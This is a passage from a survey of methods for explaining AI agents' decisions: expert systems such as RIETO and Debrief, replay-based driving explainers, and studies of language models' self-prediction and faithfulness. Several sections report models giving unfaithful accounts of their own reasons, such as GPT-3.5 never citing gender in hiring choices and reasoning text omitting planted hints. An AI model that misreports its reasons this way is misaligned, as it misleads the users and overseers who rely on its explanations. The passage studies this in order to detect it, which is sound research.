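In a sample session, the user asks why a cutting tip has size 15. RIETO replies with a rule that recommends a square tip of that size for cuts of medium chip section. The user can then ask why the rule is valid and where it came from, which is a basic textbook. Another rule limits the cutting speed for cast iron because, according to RIETO's notes, higher speeds wear out the tool. MYCIN's tetracycline rule lacked this kind of information.

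Kühn and Birk consider whether such explanations deceive the user, since the program may have reached its plan in a completely different way. They accept the objection for developers, who need to see what the program actually did. They argue that users mainly want to know whether the plan is good, and that an independent explanation can include criticism of it. If all the applicable rules support a different value, RIETO reports that it cannot justify the plan and lists those rules. If the user suggests another value, it gives the arguments for and against both.

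This is a good defence for somebody deciding whether to use the plan, but it does not help somebody who wants to know why an agent acted. The third step looks for rules that support whatever the agent did, so a program that reached a good decision by accident would still get an excellent explanation.

Johnson noted that REX and Debrief both connect decisions with features of the situation and leave out the steps in between. Debrief learns most of these connections from the agent, whereas a person has to write REX's knowledge base. AXIS combines the two approaches, because its language model receives the results of replays but also contains a lot of general knowledge about driving. Three of the five models tested generated explanations that vehicle 0 had changed lanes to avoid a "potential conflict" with vehicle 1, which suggests a concern for safety. In CEMA's analysis of a very similar scenario,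 however, journey time made the largest difference. The safety motive may have come from the simulations or from the models' general knowledge, and a reader cannot tell which.

### Explanations for users, developers and investigators

People who rely on an agent, people who build it and people who investigate its mistakes need different things from an explanation:

| Reader | Trace of the rules | Replay | Reconstruction |
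|---|---|---|---|
| User | Usually too much detail | What the decision depended on, in familiar terms | Why such a decision makes sense, with sources |
| Developer | Which rule to repair | Whether the agent depends on the right factors | Gaps and contradictions in the subject knowledge |
| Investigator | What the program did, step by step | What the agent would have done in other circumstances | Whether the decision was defensible |

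A developer can use reconstruction before the agent is working, because RIETO needs only a finished plan, which a human expert can supply. An investigator who relies on reconstruction alone risks being misled. If the rifleman that never checks its rules of engagement fires a shot that the rules happen to allow, a tool like RIETO would give the rule that permits the shot as the reason.

Replaying the shot as well would help to find the fault, because the rifleman's decision does not depend on that permission. Similarly, when Core and colleagues imported their simulated doctor program's descriptions of what each physical action requires and achieves into their explainer, they found bugs in those descriptions.

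## Reusing learned relations between situations and decisions

Debrief saves the result of every replay as a chunk, so it does not have to simulate the same decision twice. It can also use a chunk to answer questions about variants it has never tried, as long as they match the original in every respect that affected the pilot's decision.

### How one simulation answers the next question

Debrief runs the copy of the pilot only when it reaches an impasse. If an existing chunk matches a variant, the chunk supplies the answer immediately, so Debrief reaches no impasse and does not run the copy.

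The first check of the weapons decision produced a chunk whose conditions include the five reasons for firing. Suppose the record also contains the fighter's fuel level. When Debrief removes it, the five conditions still hold and the chunk still matches, which shows without a simulation that the fuel level was not critical. When Debrief removes the belief that the bogey is hostile, the chunk no longer matches, and Debrief has to simulate the pilot. According to Johnson, almost every simulation therefore finds a significant attribute, which is why the weapons decision needed only seven simulations.

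Some other programs that learn by experiment put a lot of work into designing each test, because tests in the outside world can be expensive and have lasting effects. Debrief can simply go through the attributes one by one, because its simulations have no side effects and its chunks let it skip most of the pointless simulations.

A few simulations still find no critical feature. For example, the imaginary pilot that needs only one of two identifications might first fire because of the electronic one, creating a chunk that requires it. When Debrief removes that identification, the chunk no longer matches, so Debrief runs the pilot, which fires anyway because of the E2C's report. Debrief gains a second chunk but counts neither identification as critical. Together, the two chunks cover both grounds for firing, but Debrief cannot read them, so it cannot tell the user that either identification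 is enough.

### What Debrief stores about a decision

When Debrief finishes analysing a decision, it saves its conclusions as well as the individual results:

| Kind of chunk | What it supplies in a similar situation |
|---|---|
| Simulation result | Whether the pilot would make the decision, or what it would do instead |
| Significant attributes | The list of attributes that the decision depended on |
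| Alternative | Another operator the pilot might have selected, and the state in which it would select it |

Debrief also saves the wording of its answers. In a typical session, it adds between 500 and 1,000 chunks of all kinds to its initial 1,700 or so productions.

Johnson mentions a second weapons decision but doesn't work through it, so the details here are invented. Suppose the pilot fires at another bogey, and the only difference is the bogey's altitude, which did not affect the first decision. The stored chunks match, so Debrief can give the five reasons and the alternative without running the pilot.

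Suppose instead that the second bogey is only presumed hostile, and the pilot fires anyway. The first chunk requires a bogey that is known to be hostile, so Debrief has to run the pilot to check the decision. This run produces a new chunk with the new value, which Debrief uses to rule out the irrelevant attributes as before. For the relevant attributes, the number of simulations Debrief can skip depends on the first analysis. If the pilot flew closer when it had no contact, and its choice did not depend on the bogey's intentions, the chunk from that variant still applies. Otherwise Debrief has to run the variant again. In the worst case, the second explanation takes as many simulations as the first.

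Johnson reports that the chunks speed up explanation within a single mission. He left it to future experiments to determine how much they help from one mission to the next.

### When a stored answer is safe to reuse

Let *C* be the conditions of a chunk, *a* the decision it predicts, and *D*′ the agent's decision process at the time of reuse. The chunk is safe if:

> *D*′(*s*) = *a* for every situation *s* in which *C* holds

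This can fail because *C* leaves out something the decision depended on, or because the agent has changed since it learned the chunk.

The Soar manual defines a chunk as correct if the agent would go through its original reasoning again and reach the same result when the chunk is stopped from firing. An experimenter could test a sample of Debrief's chunks by switching each one off and running the pilot in new situations that match that chunk's conditions.

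A simple chunk is unsafe to reuse when an agent decides partly by chance, because the same situation can lead to different decisions. Soar therefore doesn't add a chunk if the reasoning behind it involved an operator that the agent selected at random or by values learned from rewards. For an agent whose decisions vary, a stored relation would have to include the estimated probability of the decision and the number of replays used to estimate it.

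A change to the agent is harder to notice. Suppose a developer adds a rule that the pilot may fire only when the bogey is in missile range. The old chunk would still match and would satisfy Debrief's initial check that the decision recurs, so the new rule would never run. Debrief would give the old five reasons and omit the range. The safest policy is to discard the chunks about a program whenever someone changes it, since relearning them takes only seven simulations per decision.

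### Chunks that are too narrow, too broad or too slow

A chunk is *over-specific* if it requires details that made no difference. This is why the manual's arithmetic program learned 1,263 chunks under Soar's old method and only 8 under the new one. One old chunk works out the last digit of a subtraction such as 500 − 7, where the agent has to borrow across a zero. It applies only if the three digits on top are 5, 0 and 0 and the digit to subtract is 7. The corresponding new chunk applies whenever the top digit is smaller than the one below it, the next top digit to the left is 0, and the one after that is at least 1.

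The new method gets this generality from the rules themselves:

1. Each time a rule fires, Soar records the variables and comparisons in the rule as well as the values it matched.
2. Soar works out which variables in different rules refer to the same thing. If one rule creates a fact and another rule tests it, the corresponding variables share an *identity*.
3. Soar keeps an exact value only where one of the rules specified that value.
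4. It replaces all other values with variables, using the same variable wherever the identity is the same, and adds the comparisons that the rules made.

If a pilot's rule compares the bogey's distance with the range of its missile, the new chunk requires only that the distance be less than the range.

Calculations in the middle of the reasoning can still make a chunk too narrow. For example, a pilot might add two speeds to get a closing speed and then check that it is below some limit. Soar cannot express "the sum of these speeds is below the limit" in the conditions of a single rule, so the chunk requires the exact speeds from the original case. The chunk is correct but will rarely match, and when it doesn't, Debrief only has to run an extra simulation.

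An *over-general* chunk is worse because it fires where the agent would have decided differently, and Debrief then gives a wrong answer without running the pilot. One cause is Soar's difficulty with absent facts. Soar has a filter that rejects chunks based on the absence of a fact within the subgoal, but it is off by default because some agents would learn nothing with it on. Another cause is a conclusion that the agent reaches only after trying every available operator, because no fact in the original situation corresponds to having run out of options. The chunk's conditions also omit facts that the agent recalls from long-term memory inside the subgoal. Debrief avoids this last problem by putting the recalled state in the level above the subgoal, where Soar treats it as part of the situation.

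Finally, checking a chunk's conditions can take more time than the chunk saves. The weapons chunk concerns one bogey and is quick to check. But if a chunk relates any three aircraft to one another and the state contains 20, there could be 8,000 combinations to check. Soar reduces the work by reordering the conditions so that those with many possible matches usually come last.

### Adapting an explanation that almost fits

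Chunking is a form of *explanation-based generalisation*, which draws a general rule from a single case. One case is enough because the program already has the rules that connect the facts to the result. But a chunk can't be used when a situation only nearly matches it.

Schank and Leake (1989), in *Creativity and Learning in a Case-Based Explainer*, proposed a more flexible kind of reuse. Their program, SWALE, tried to explain the unexpected death of a successful young racehorse. It searched its memory for explanations of similar events and found one about Jim Fixx, a runner who died when jogging overstrained his defective heart. The horse did not jog, so SWALE replaced jogging with racing, which gave the possible explanation that racing had overstrained a defective heart in the horse.

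This method can suggest causes that no stored rule would produce, but they may be wrong. Suppose Debrief had a stored explanation that the simulated pilot broke off an attack because it was low on fuel, and the pilot later broke off another attack when it had plenty of fuel. An adapted explanation might be that it was low on missiles. Unlike SWALE's explanation about the horse, this one can be tested by rerunning the situation with more missiles to see whether the pilot continues the attack.

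*REFLECT*, a method for finding errors in the runs of language-model agents, similarly combines guessing and testing. It guesses which step was faulty, replays the run with a correction designed for that diagnosis, and uses the result to refine the diagnosis.

### Training a model to find the faulty step

A language model has no readable rules from which to derive a chunk, so researchers have collected the results of many replays and trained a model to predict the results of new ones.

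Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AgenTracer*, did this for failures in multi-agent systems. They collected runs from six systems on six sets of coding, mathematics and general tasks, and labelled the decisive step in two ways:

- **Failed runs.** DeepSeek-R1, which had access to the correct answer, went through the steps from the beginning and proposed a small correction to each. After each correction, the system ran on from that point. The first step whose correction led to success became the label.
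- **Successful runs.** The researchers had DeepSeek-R1 corrupt a randomly chosen step and let the system continue. If the run then failed, the corrupted step became the label.

This produced more than 2,000 labelled failures, which the researchers used to train AgenTracer-8B, a version of the small model Qwen3-8B, by reinforcement learning. Half of the reward was for naming the right agent, and half depended on how close the model's answer was to the right step. An exact answer earned full credit for that half, missing by one step earned 61%, and missing by two earned 14%.

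These are the percentages of runs in which each model found the right step without seeing the correct answer to the task:

| Test | Qwen3-8B, untrained | AgenTracer-8B | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, hand-built system | 3.5% | 20.7% | 19.0% |
| Who&When, automatically built systems | 5.6% | 37.3% | 38.8% |
| Held-out runs, coding | 1.2% | 18.9% | 11.0% |
| Held-out runs, mathematics | 13.0% | 57.6% | 46.0% |
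| Held-out runs, general tasks | 15.3% | 35.6% | 29.8% |

Training clearly helped, and the benefit carried over to runs from outside the training collection. AgenTracer-8B compares less impressively with larger models on Who&When, where it found the right step in about 59 of the 184 runs and Claude Sonnet 4 did so in about 60, though AgenTracer-8B costs little to run. Both did much worse on this test than the newer methods DeFA and CoLFA.

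The labels for failed runs may also be wrong. The published procedure reruns the system once after each correction and accepts the first success, with no control that repeats the original action. Canale and Soulis found in their shop simulation that agents often recover by themselves. If a rerun succeeded by luck 10% of the time, the procedure would stop too early in 65% of runs whose real error came after ten harmless steps. A model trained on such labels would too often identify early steps as the cause of failure.

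Zhang, Wang and colleagues also gave AgenTracer-8B's diagnoses to the systems that had failed and let them try again over three rounds. Performance rose by 4.8% to 14.2%. The largest gain, on a set of mathematics problems, was for MaAS, which was not among the six systems in the training data. An imperfect diagnosis can therefore still be useful to an agent that gets another attempt, even if it would be a poor basis for telling an investigator what went wrong.

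### Training a model to predict its own decisions

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to predict how its own answers would change if a hint were removed. Qwen3-8B answered multiple-choice questions that ended with a hint such as "Hint: B", then answered them again without the hint. The researchers trained a copy of the model to predict the second answer. A prediction counted as correct only if it stated both whether the answer would change and what the new answer would be. The trained copy was right 83.4% of the time on new questions, compared with 8.9% for the untrained model, which hardly ever predicted a change. A Llama model trained on the same data about Qwen was right 58.1% of the time.

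Hints are an obvious factor, and there was only one kind. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) covers a much wider range of behaviour, taken mostly from real conversations with chatbots. In one case, a user asked about the function `randomNum(max, min)`. In 26 of 30 runs, Google's Gemma-3-27B gave the range of `randomNum(10, 2)` as 2 to 9, when it is really 2 to 11. When the researchers renamed the two inputs *a* and *b*, the model made this mistake in only 1 of 30 runs, so the misleading names were the main cause.

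An investigating model found thousands of such cases and tested possible causes by editing the prompts. Karvonen and colleagues turned the results into yes-or-no questions, such as whether renaming the inputs would change the answer. The correct response was "yes" if the edit had changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and "no" if it had changed it by at most 15. They trained Qwen3-8B on 36,824 of these questions about itself, and the larger Qwen3.5-397B on 40,368.

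On new cases, both models became about as good as Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model that read the same transcripts without any special training. This was also true of conversations from a different source, which a program had generated to provoke bad behaviour. The researchers then tested the models on hints, which they had not specifically trained on. Half of the cases were ones in which the hint had changed the answer, so guessing would give 50%. These approximate accuracies follow from the error rates they report:

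| Model and type of hint | Before training | After training | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, user's opinion on a moral question | 50% | 87% | 78% |
| Qwen3-8B, suggested answer to a test question | 50% | 65% | 83% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, user's opinion on a moral question | 50% | 56% | 65% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, suggested answer to a test question | 59% | 72% | 80% |

The training transferred in every case, but unevenly. The larger model still answered "no" too often and missed 89% of the cases where the user's opinion had changed its moral judgement.

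Karvonen and colleagues also trained the models to write full explanations of their behaviour, with less success. The explanations helped weak models predict the effects of edits, but they were specific, confident and often wrong, so they misled strong models.

It is unclear whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model can. Li and colleagues found a large advantage in experiments with hints. But when Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same 23,944 questions about one of the two models, the other predicted that model's behaviour as well as the model itself did. They suggest that the advantage may be fragile, or may appear only after more training when the behaviour is so varied. The result is convenient for investigators because they can use a separate model to make the predictions, without altering the agent.

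As Karvonen and colleagues point out, someone who can run the agent does not need to predict the result of an edit. Prediction could still save a lot of work when there are many possible edits, since one question replaces the 30 runs they used to measure each variant. But Debrief runs a simulation when no chunk matches, whereas a trained model answers even when the situation is unlike any in its training data. It is therefore safer to use the predictions to choose which variants to replay, and to base the explanation on the replays.

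### When someone updates the model

Training a model to predict itself also changes the model, so it may learn to describe how it used to behave. Debrief did not have this problem. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, tested for it with hints, moral judgements and refusals. They recorded how the original model responded to each change in its input, trained it to predict those responses, and then measured how the trained model behaved.

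The model's predictions fitted its old behaviour better than its new behaviour unless training also penalised it for drifting away from its original answers. With the penalty, its behaviour still drifted a little, but its predictions fitted the new behaviour better. In the hint test, they matched the model's current behaviour 88% of the time and its original behaviour 78.5% of the time, even though all the training labels described the original. When the current and original behaviour differed and the prediction matched one of them, it matched the current behaviour in 79% of cases.

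The effect survived when Guo and colleagues deliberately made some of the labels wrong, as long as at least 70% agreed with the model's current behaviour. At 60% or below, the predictions became poor overall. But they also trained Qwen3-8B on labels that described Llama. These labels were right for Qwen only 53% of the time at the start, yet the predictions still fitted Qwen's own behaviour best, with an accuracy of 69%. Random errors may do more damage than consistent differences between two models. The researchers regard their explanation of when the effect occurs as incomplete, and they found some evidence against it.

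The researchers then trained the model to give particular answers to nonsense questions while it was learning to predict its own behavior. This training included no examples of how a hint would affect those answers. The model correctly predicted the effect of removing a hint for 90.5% of the questions it had trained on and 79.8% of new ones. A model without the nonsense training predicted these results no better than chance. The trained model's predictions also followed less artificial changes in its behavior, such as a greater tendency to agree with users after training on friendly conversations.

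In these experiments, the model learned to predict itself while its behaviour was changing, but updates usually come later. *Looking Inward* (2024) tested that order by taking a model that had already learned to predict itself and training it on 1,000 examples of another model's behaviour. The study reports that the model predicted its changed behaviour without new training in prediction. Karvonen and colleagues suggest avoiding the problem of later updates by teaching self-prediction last, with a penalty for changing the rest of the model's behaviour. When they tried this penalty on Qwen3-8B, the model's ordinary behaviour hardly changed, but its predictions were no more accurate than without the penalty.

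A separate predictor such as AgenTracer-8B cannot adjust to an update in this way, because nothing connects it to the agent it describes. Before relying on its predictions about a new version of the agent, an investigator could replay a few hundred of the old variants with that version. If many of the results have changed, the old labels are out of date and the predictor needs new ones.

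## Testing whether the explanations are true and useful

Replay reduces the guesswork in an explanation but does not remove it, so the explanations still need testing. Researchers do this in four main ways:

| Test | What a good result shows | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Plant a cause and see whether the explanation includes it | The method can find causes of that kind | Whether it can find causes that nobody planted, which may be less obvious |
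| Use the explanation to predict what the agent will do in new situations | The explanation contains information about how the agent behaves | Whether the agent actually reasoned that way |
| Ask users to rate the explanation | People find it clear and believable | Whether it is true |
| See whether users make better decisions with it | It is useful for that task | Whether it would help with a different task |

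The tests can disagree. Passengers might rate highly the explanation that a car changed lanes for safety, even if it did so only to save time. A researcher who plants a cause knows the right answer, but the planted cause is often simple. Shah's tests of Causal Agent Replay, for example, used small artificial models.

### What Navy pilots thought of Debrief

Johnson tried Debrief's explanations on fighter pilots from the US Naval Reserve. He reports that the explanations were "extremely helpful" for checking the simulated pilot's performance and building confidence in it. The pilots often wanted to question statements in the middle of an explanation, so Johnson added questions about beliefs. He considered Debrief's English its weakest point, but the pilots did not mind much, because they mainly wanted to know how the simulated pilot was thinking.

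These sessions were meant to guide the system's development, and they did, but they are weak evidence that the explanations work. Johnson does not give the number of pilots or any ratings, and he had no comparison group that judged the same missions without Debrief. Also, fighter pilots can tell whether a reason for firing a missile is sensible, but not whether the program fired for that reason.

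Debrief covers 66 types of event in fights against one or two enemy aircraft, but Johnson doesn't report how many of its explanations were correct.

### CEMA's explanations compared with people's

Gyevnar and colleagues ran two online surveys about the four driving scenarios they had used to test CEMA. In the first, 54 people watched animated videos and explained the self-driving car's behaviour in their own words. The researchers discarded 26 of the 408 explanations because they had no content (for example, "I don't know") and had other people rate the rest.

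In the second survey, 200 people rated explanations on a five-point scale. For each scenario, a participant saw ten explanations, drawn at random from five by CEMA and 25 of the best-rated human ones. Some participants saw CEMA's explanations in bold. The participants also answered nine questions about their trust in self-driving cars, half of them before rating the explanations and half afterwards. These are the main estimates:

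| Comparison | Difference | Standard error | Published p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating of human explanations, relative to CEMA's | −0.16 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| The same, when CEMA's were not in bold | −0.22 | 0.08 | below 0.05 |
| Trust after seeing explanations, relative to before | +0.11 | 0.05 | below 0.05 |
| Trust, with higher ratings of CEMA's explanations | +0.35 | 0.15 | about 0 |
| Trust, with higher ratings of human explanations | +0.12 | 0.15 | 0.85 |

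A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real difference. Some of the published p-values do not fit the other figures. A difference of 0.16 with a standard error of 0.08 would normally give a p-value of about 0.05, not 0.21, and the p-value in the last row should be about 0.4.

Whichever figures are right, CEMA's explanations were rated about as highly as the best human ones, averaging around 3.3, which is a respectable result for sentences built from a fixed template. But the people who wrote the human explanations and the people who did the rating had only watched the videos, so none of them could check an explanation against the planner that drove the car.

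### Whether more trust is the right aim

The rise in trust is hard to attribute to CEMA. Only five of the 30 explanations for each scenario came from CEMA, so participants who answered the trust questions after reading the explanations had mostly read ones written by other people. Participants who rated CEMA's explanations highly trusted the cars more, but people who already like self-driving cars may rate both the explanations and their trust in the cars more highly. To measure CEMA's own effect, the researchers would have had to randomly assign participants to read either CEMA's explanations or human ones.

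Trust also remained low, at an estimated 1.53 before the explanations. Several participants said they would have preferred more cautious driving. In one scenario, a passenger asks why the car entered a junction without stopping, and CEMA's explanation is that stopping would have increased the journey time. A passenger may understand this explanation and trust the car less after reading it.

Increasing trust is a poor aim by itself. If a simulated rifleman never checks its rules of engagement, a true explanation should make people trust it less. A better experiment would include a sound agent and a faulty one, and test whether explanations raise trust in the sound agent and lower it in the faulty one.

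### AXIS's scores

For AXIS, Gyevnár and colleagues replaced the human raters with a language model, Claude 3.5. Claude gave each explanation two scores from 1 to 5. The preference score combined completeness, satisfaction, trustworthiness and detail, and the correctness score measured agreement with an expert's explanation. Claude also used each explanation to predict a vehicle's goal and next action, choosing each from four options.

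The researchers compared AXIS with explanations that the same models wrote from the recorded drive alone, without any simulations. In this table, the score without simulations comes before the arrow and the score with AXIS comes after it:

| Model | Preference | Correctness | Goal predicted | Action predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 2.86 → 2.50 | 3.00 → 3.23 | 59% → 73% | 59% → 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.69 → 3.49 | 2.64 → 3.18 | 50% → 73% | 59% → 45% |
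| Llama 3.3-70B | 2.81 → 2.36 | 3.14 → 3.59 | 45% → 64% | 27% → 64% |
| o4-mini | 3.19 → 3.15 | 3.59 → 4.23 | 55% → 68% | 59% → 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.33 → 3.37 | 3.73 → 4.00 | 50% → 50% | 59% → 50% |

(The paper's list of models has o1 instead of o4-mini.) Correctness rose for all five models, but preference and action prediction each fell for three. The grader predicted the action correctly 53% of the time without an explanation, and slightly less often with the AXIS explanations from the two DeepSeek models. Most of these differences could be due to chance. The percentages are consistent with 22 questions per model, which would make DeepSeek-V3's 14-point fall a difference of three questions.

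The correctness scores have a more serious problem. The researchers reported the provisional explanation from whichever round had the best combination of preference and correctness. If the scores vary by chance, picking the best of about five rounds will raise the average even when the simulations add nothing. The models without simulations apparently had only one attempt. A user could not pick the best round this way, because scoring correctness requires comparing the explanation with an expert's. The prediction scores are more trustworthy in this respect, because the researchers did not use them to choose the round.

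### People like explanations that mention a purpose

Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, studied which kinds of explanation people prefer. They had 54 people watch driving videos and answer four prompts about each one:

- **Description:** what the car did.
- **Purpose:** why it took these actions and not others to reach its goal.
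- **Mechanism:** how the situation influenced it.
- **Counterfactual:** what changes to the situation would have made it act differently.

Another 382 people rated the answers, except the plain descriptions. They rated answers to the purpose and mechanism prompts slightly higher than answers to the counterfactual prompt, by 0.09 and 0.10. The best predictor of both quality and trust ratings, however, was how much an explanation seemed to refer to the car's goals or intentions. It made no significant difference whether the writers believed a person or a computer was driving. Even when the prompt asked only for a description, 38% of the answers mentioned a purpose.

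Replay naturally produces counterfactual statements such as "If vehicle 1 had not braked, I would have stayed in my lane", which directly report the result of a replay. Passengers may prefer "I changed lanes so as not to get stuck behind vehicle 1", but supporting that explanation requires a replay that forces the car to stay in its lane.

The explanation people prefer is not necessarily the more useful one. Gyevnar and colleagues cite earlier experiments with much simpler programs, such as one that judges whether a driver is over the alcohol limit. In those experiments, counterfactual explanations were better at helping people predict what the program would do.

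### Whether people decide better

None of these evaluations measured whether users made better decisions, which is the reason for having explanations. In a fairly simple test of Debrief, evaluators would approve or reject 20 simulated pilots, ten of which have a planted fault, such as ignoring the rules of engagement. Half the evaluators would have Debrief's explanations and half would have only recordings of the missions. The experimenter would count the faulty pilots each group approved and the sound ones it rejected. If the explanations led evaluators to approve more pilots of both kinds, they would have increased trust without improving judgement.

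AgenTracer's diagnoses helped AI systems that had failed do better on their next attempts, but helping a person decide whether to deploy a system is a different task.

### Checking the reasons an agent gives

A language-model agent can answer "why did you do that?" immediately, without any experiments. The answer is cheap and usually plausible, but the agent may have made its decision for other reasons. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) gives a practical definition of a faithful explanation, based on changing one factor at a time. The explanation should mention the factor if changing it changes the decision, and not otherwise. That gives four possible results:

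| | Changing the factor changes the decision | Changing it makes no difference |
|---|---|---|
| **The explanation mentions it** | Supported reason | Unsupported reason |
| **The explanation omits it** | Hidden reason | Correct omission |

Suppose an agent refuses a refund and explains that the order is more than 30 days old. The investigator changes the order's age to ten days and replays the decision several times. If the agent now grants the refund, the result supports its explanation. The investigator should also change something the agent did not mention but may have reacted to, such as the customer's rude tone. If a polite customer with the same old order gets the refund, the tone affected the decision and the agent's explanation left it out.

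An unsupported reason may still be true, because the agent may have had a second good reason to refuse, such as damage to the item. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) also warns against treating a single run as definitive evidence, and notes that asking a model for an explanation can make its answers less accurate. The replays should therefore include a request for reasons if the original did.

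*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a model's explanations leaving out a factor that affected its decision. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman, each briefly described, was better qualified for a nursing job. Over 100 trials, it chose the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped only the candidates' genders, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations often cited age, skills and personality, but never gender.

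To measure this for every factor in a question, they define:

> causal effect = the average, over the factor's other possible values, of KL(answers in the variant ‖ answers to the original)
>
> stated effect = how often the explanations present the factor as a reason, averaged over the original and its variants
>
> faithfulness = the correlation between causal and stated effects across the factors

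The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is 0 when the model gives each answer as often in one version as in the other, and it grows as those frequencies move apart. In the nurse example, where the swap is the only variant, gender has a causal effect of 0.42 and a stated effect of 0.

The final correlation measures only whether the two sets of numbers follow the same pattern. If three factors had causal effects of 0.4, 0.2 and 0, and the explanations mentioned them 10%, 5% and 0% of the time, the correlation would be 1, even though most explanations left out both factors that mattered. The results for individual factors are more informative. Matton and colleagues found, for example, that GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet all gave misleading accounts of which medical evidence had influenced their answers.

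A more demanding test is to have the model name the change that would alter its decision, then make that change and see whether the decision changes. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) does this and also measures how small the change is, because a model could otherwise pass by rewriting the whole question. The study's third measure, overlap with the evidence people marked as important, is less relevant to whether an explanation is true, since a model may decide for reasons no person would choose.

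Another program can check the explanations. In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026), a language model explains the behaviour of a separate trained policy. It splits its draft into individual claims, marks those with weak support, and tests each marked claim with up to three tool calls. Some tools, for instance, edit the policy's situation and show what the policy does. If a replay contradicts other evidence, the final explanation follows the replay. This method makes good use of a language model, because the model can suggest reasons quickly but cannot guarantee that they are correct.

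### What the reasoning text leaves out

A model's written reasoning may not be an accurate record of how it decided. Researchers often test this by planting a hint in the question. If the hint changes the answer, an accurate account of the decision should mention it. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers inserted six kinds of hint into multiple-choice questions for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1.

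Karvonen and colleagues applied the same test to explanations that models gave after answering. When a hint such as a professor's opinion had changed Qwen3-8B's answer to a test question, its explanation mentioned the hint only 9% of the time. The figure for the much larger Qwen3.5-397B was 38%. When the user's opinion had changed a model's verdict on a moral question, the explanation almost never mentioned that opinion.

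The test also needs cases where the hint made no difference. Claude Opus 4.8, which read the same transcripts, attributed every moral verdict to the user's opinion. It was right in all the cases where the opinion had mattered and wrong in all the others, which is no better than guessing.

Planted hints are unusually obvious, but Karvonen and colleagues also found misleading reasoning in responses to ordinary requests. One user asked for a short story about two shows from a list of 14. Qwen3-8B chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 runs, and its reasoning text attributed the choice to the show's popularity. The show's position in the list mattered far more. When the researchers moved it from the top to the bottom, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 runs.

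Reasoning text can also omit the decision. Another user asked for an alternative history in which Woodrow Wilson was a fascist dictator, but the model described a peace-seeking Wilson in 29 of 30 responses. In 27 of the 30, its reasoning didn't discuss how to portray him. Replacing Wilson's name with an invented one reduced the peaceful portrayals to 3 of 30. This showed that the model's knowledge of the real Wilson had overridden the request, which the reasoning alone did not reveal.

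Some of the mismatch may arise because the explanations are incomplete rather than wrong. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) sampled 128 chains of reasoning per question and calculated how often at least one of *k* samples was faithful about the hint. For Gemma-3-4B and a hint attributed to a professor, the rate approached 90% with 16 samples. The two other models stayed below 50%, and extra samples hardly helped with hints hidden in metadata or marked by black squares. The distinction is useful to a researcher who can compare 16 explanations, but a user who reads only one can be misled whether it is incomplete or wrong.

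An experimenter can also change the reasoning itself. *Project Ariadne* (2026) forced an agent to start from the premise that people are not changing the climate. The agent's final answer was almost the same as before (similarity score 0.97), and the paper concludes that the reasoning was a justification added afterwards. That may be true, but the result does not establish it, because the agent could have used its other knowledge about the climate to reject the false premise, which would be a good thing.

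Poker makes the gap easier to measure because researchers can calculate a reference action for every decision. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, checked whether an agent's conclusion followed from its reasoning and whether its action followed from its conclusion. The agents failed mostly at the first step. They sometimes stated a rule, estimated the inputs correctly, and then drew a conclusion that broke the rule. When the Haiku model did this, it chose the more cautious option 99.5% of the time. Telling it to apply its rule mechanically cut these errors from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%. The agent could evidently follow the rule, so its stated reasoning had left out a preference for caution.

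### Predicting a model from its explanations

If an explanation reveals how a model decides, a reader should be able to predict the model's other decisions. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models this way. A model might judge from a short description whether a patient has heart disease, for example, and explain its answer. Five other language models then predicted its answer for a similar patient, both with and without the explanation. The researchers used 7,000 such pairs, from data on health, business and moral dilemmas, and scored the explanations by:

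> gain = (accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

If an explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 79%, it removes 9 of the 30 points of error, a gain of 30%. The models' average gains ranged from 11% to 37%. Explanations helped least with moral dilemmas (6%) and most with one set of diabetes cases (43%).

Between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car drive on and kill four men instead of swerving into four women, citing a principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

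Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one written by an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The original explanations were better by only 2 to 4 percentage points. For the leading Claude models, the gain was 30% with their own explanations and 28% with other models'. Most of the benefit therefore came from having any sensible explanation of the answer, and only a small part came from information the model had about itself.

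Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, had human users and language models predict a model's behavior before and after reading its explanations. The explanations helped both, but the amount of help depended on how the researchers had built the variants.

Karvonen and colleagues found that explanations by untrained Qwen models did not help any of five predictors, ranging from a small Gemma model to Opus 4.8, to predict the effects of edits. Three tools for reading a model's internal activity did not help either. These results are probably less encouraging than Mayne and colleagues' because the two teams asked different kinds of question. Mayne and colleagues used records with a handful of standard features, while Karvonen and colleagues looked for surprising behaviour in open-ended conversations. The second kind of question is closer to real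 use, because an investigator usually asks about a decision that was surprising.

### When the variant is to blame

A mismatch between an explanation and a replay can be the experimenter's fault. Mayne and colleagues criticise several earlier tests for using badly built variants. Inserting random words creates questions nobody would ask. When they applied the method from *Walk the Talk?* to breast cancer records, it produced patients with medically inconsistent details, and a model's explanation of its decision about a real patient can't reasonably be expected to apply to them.

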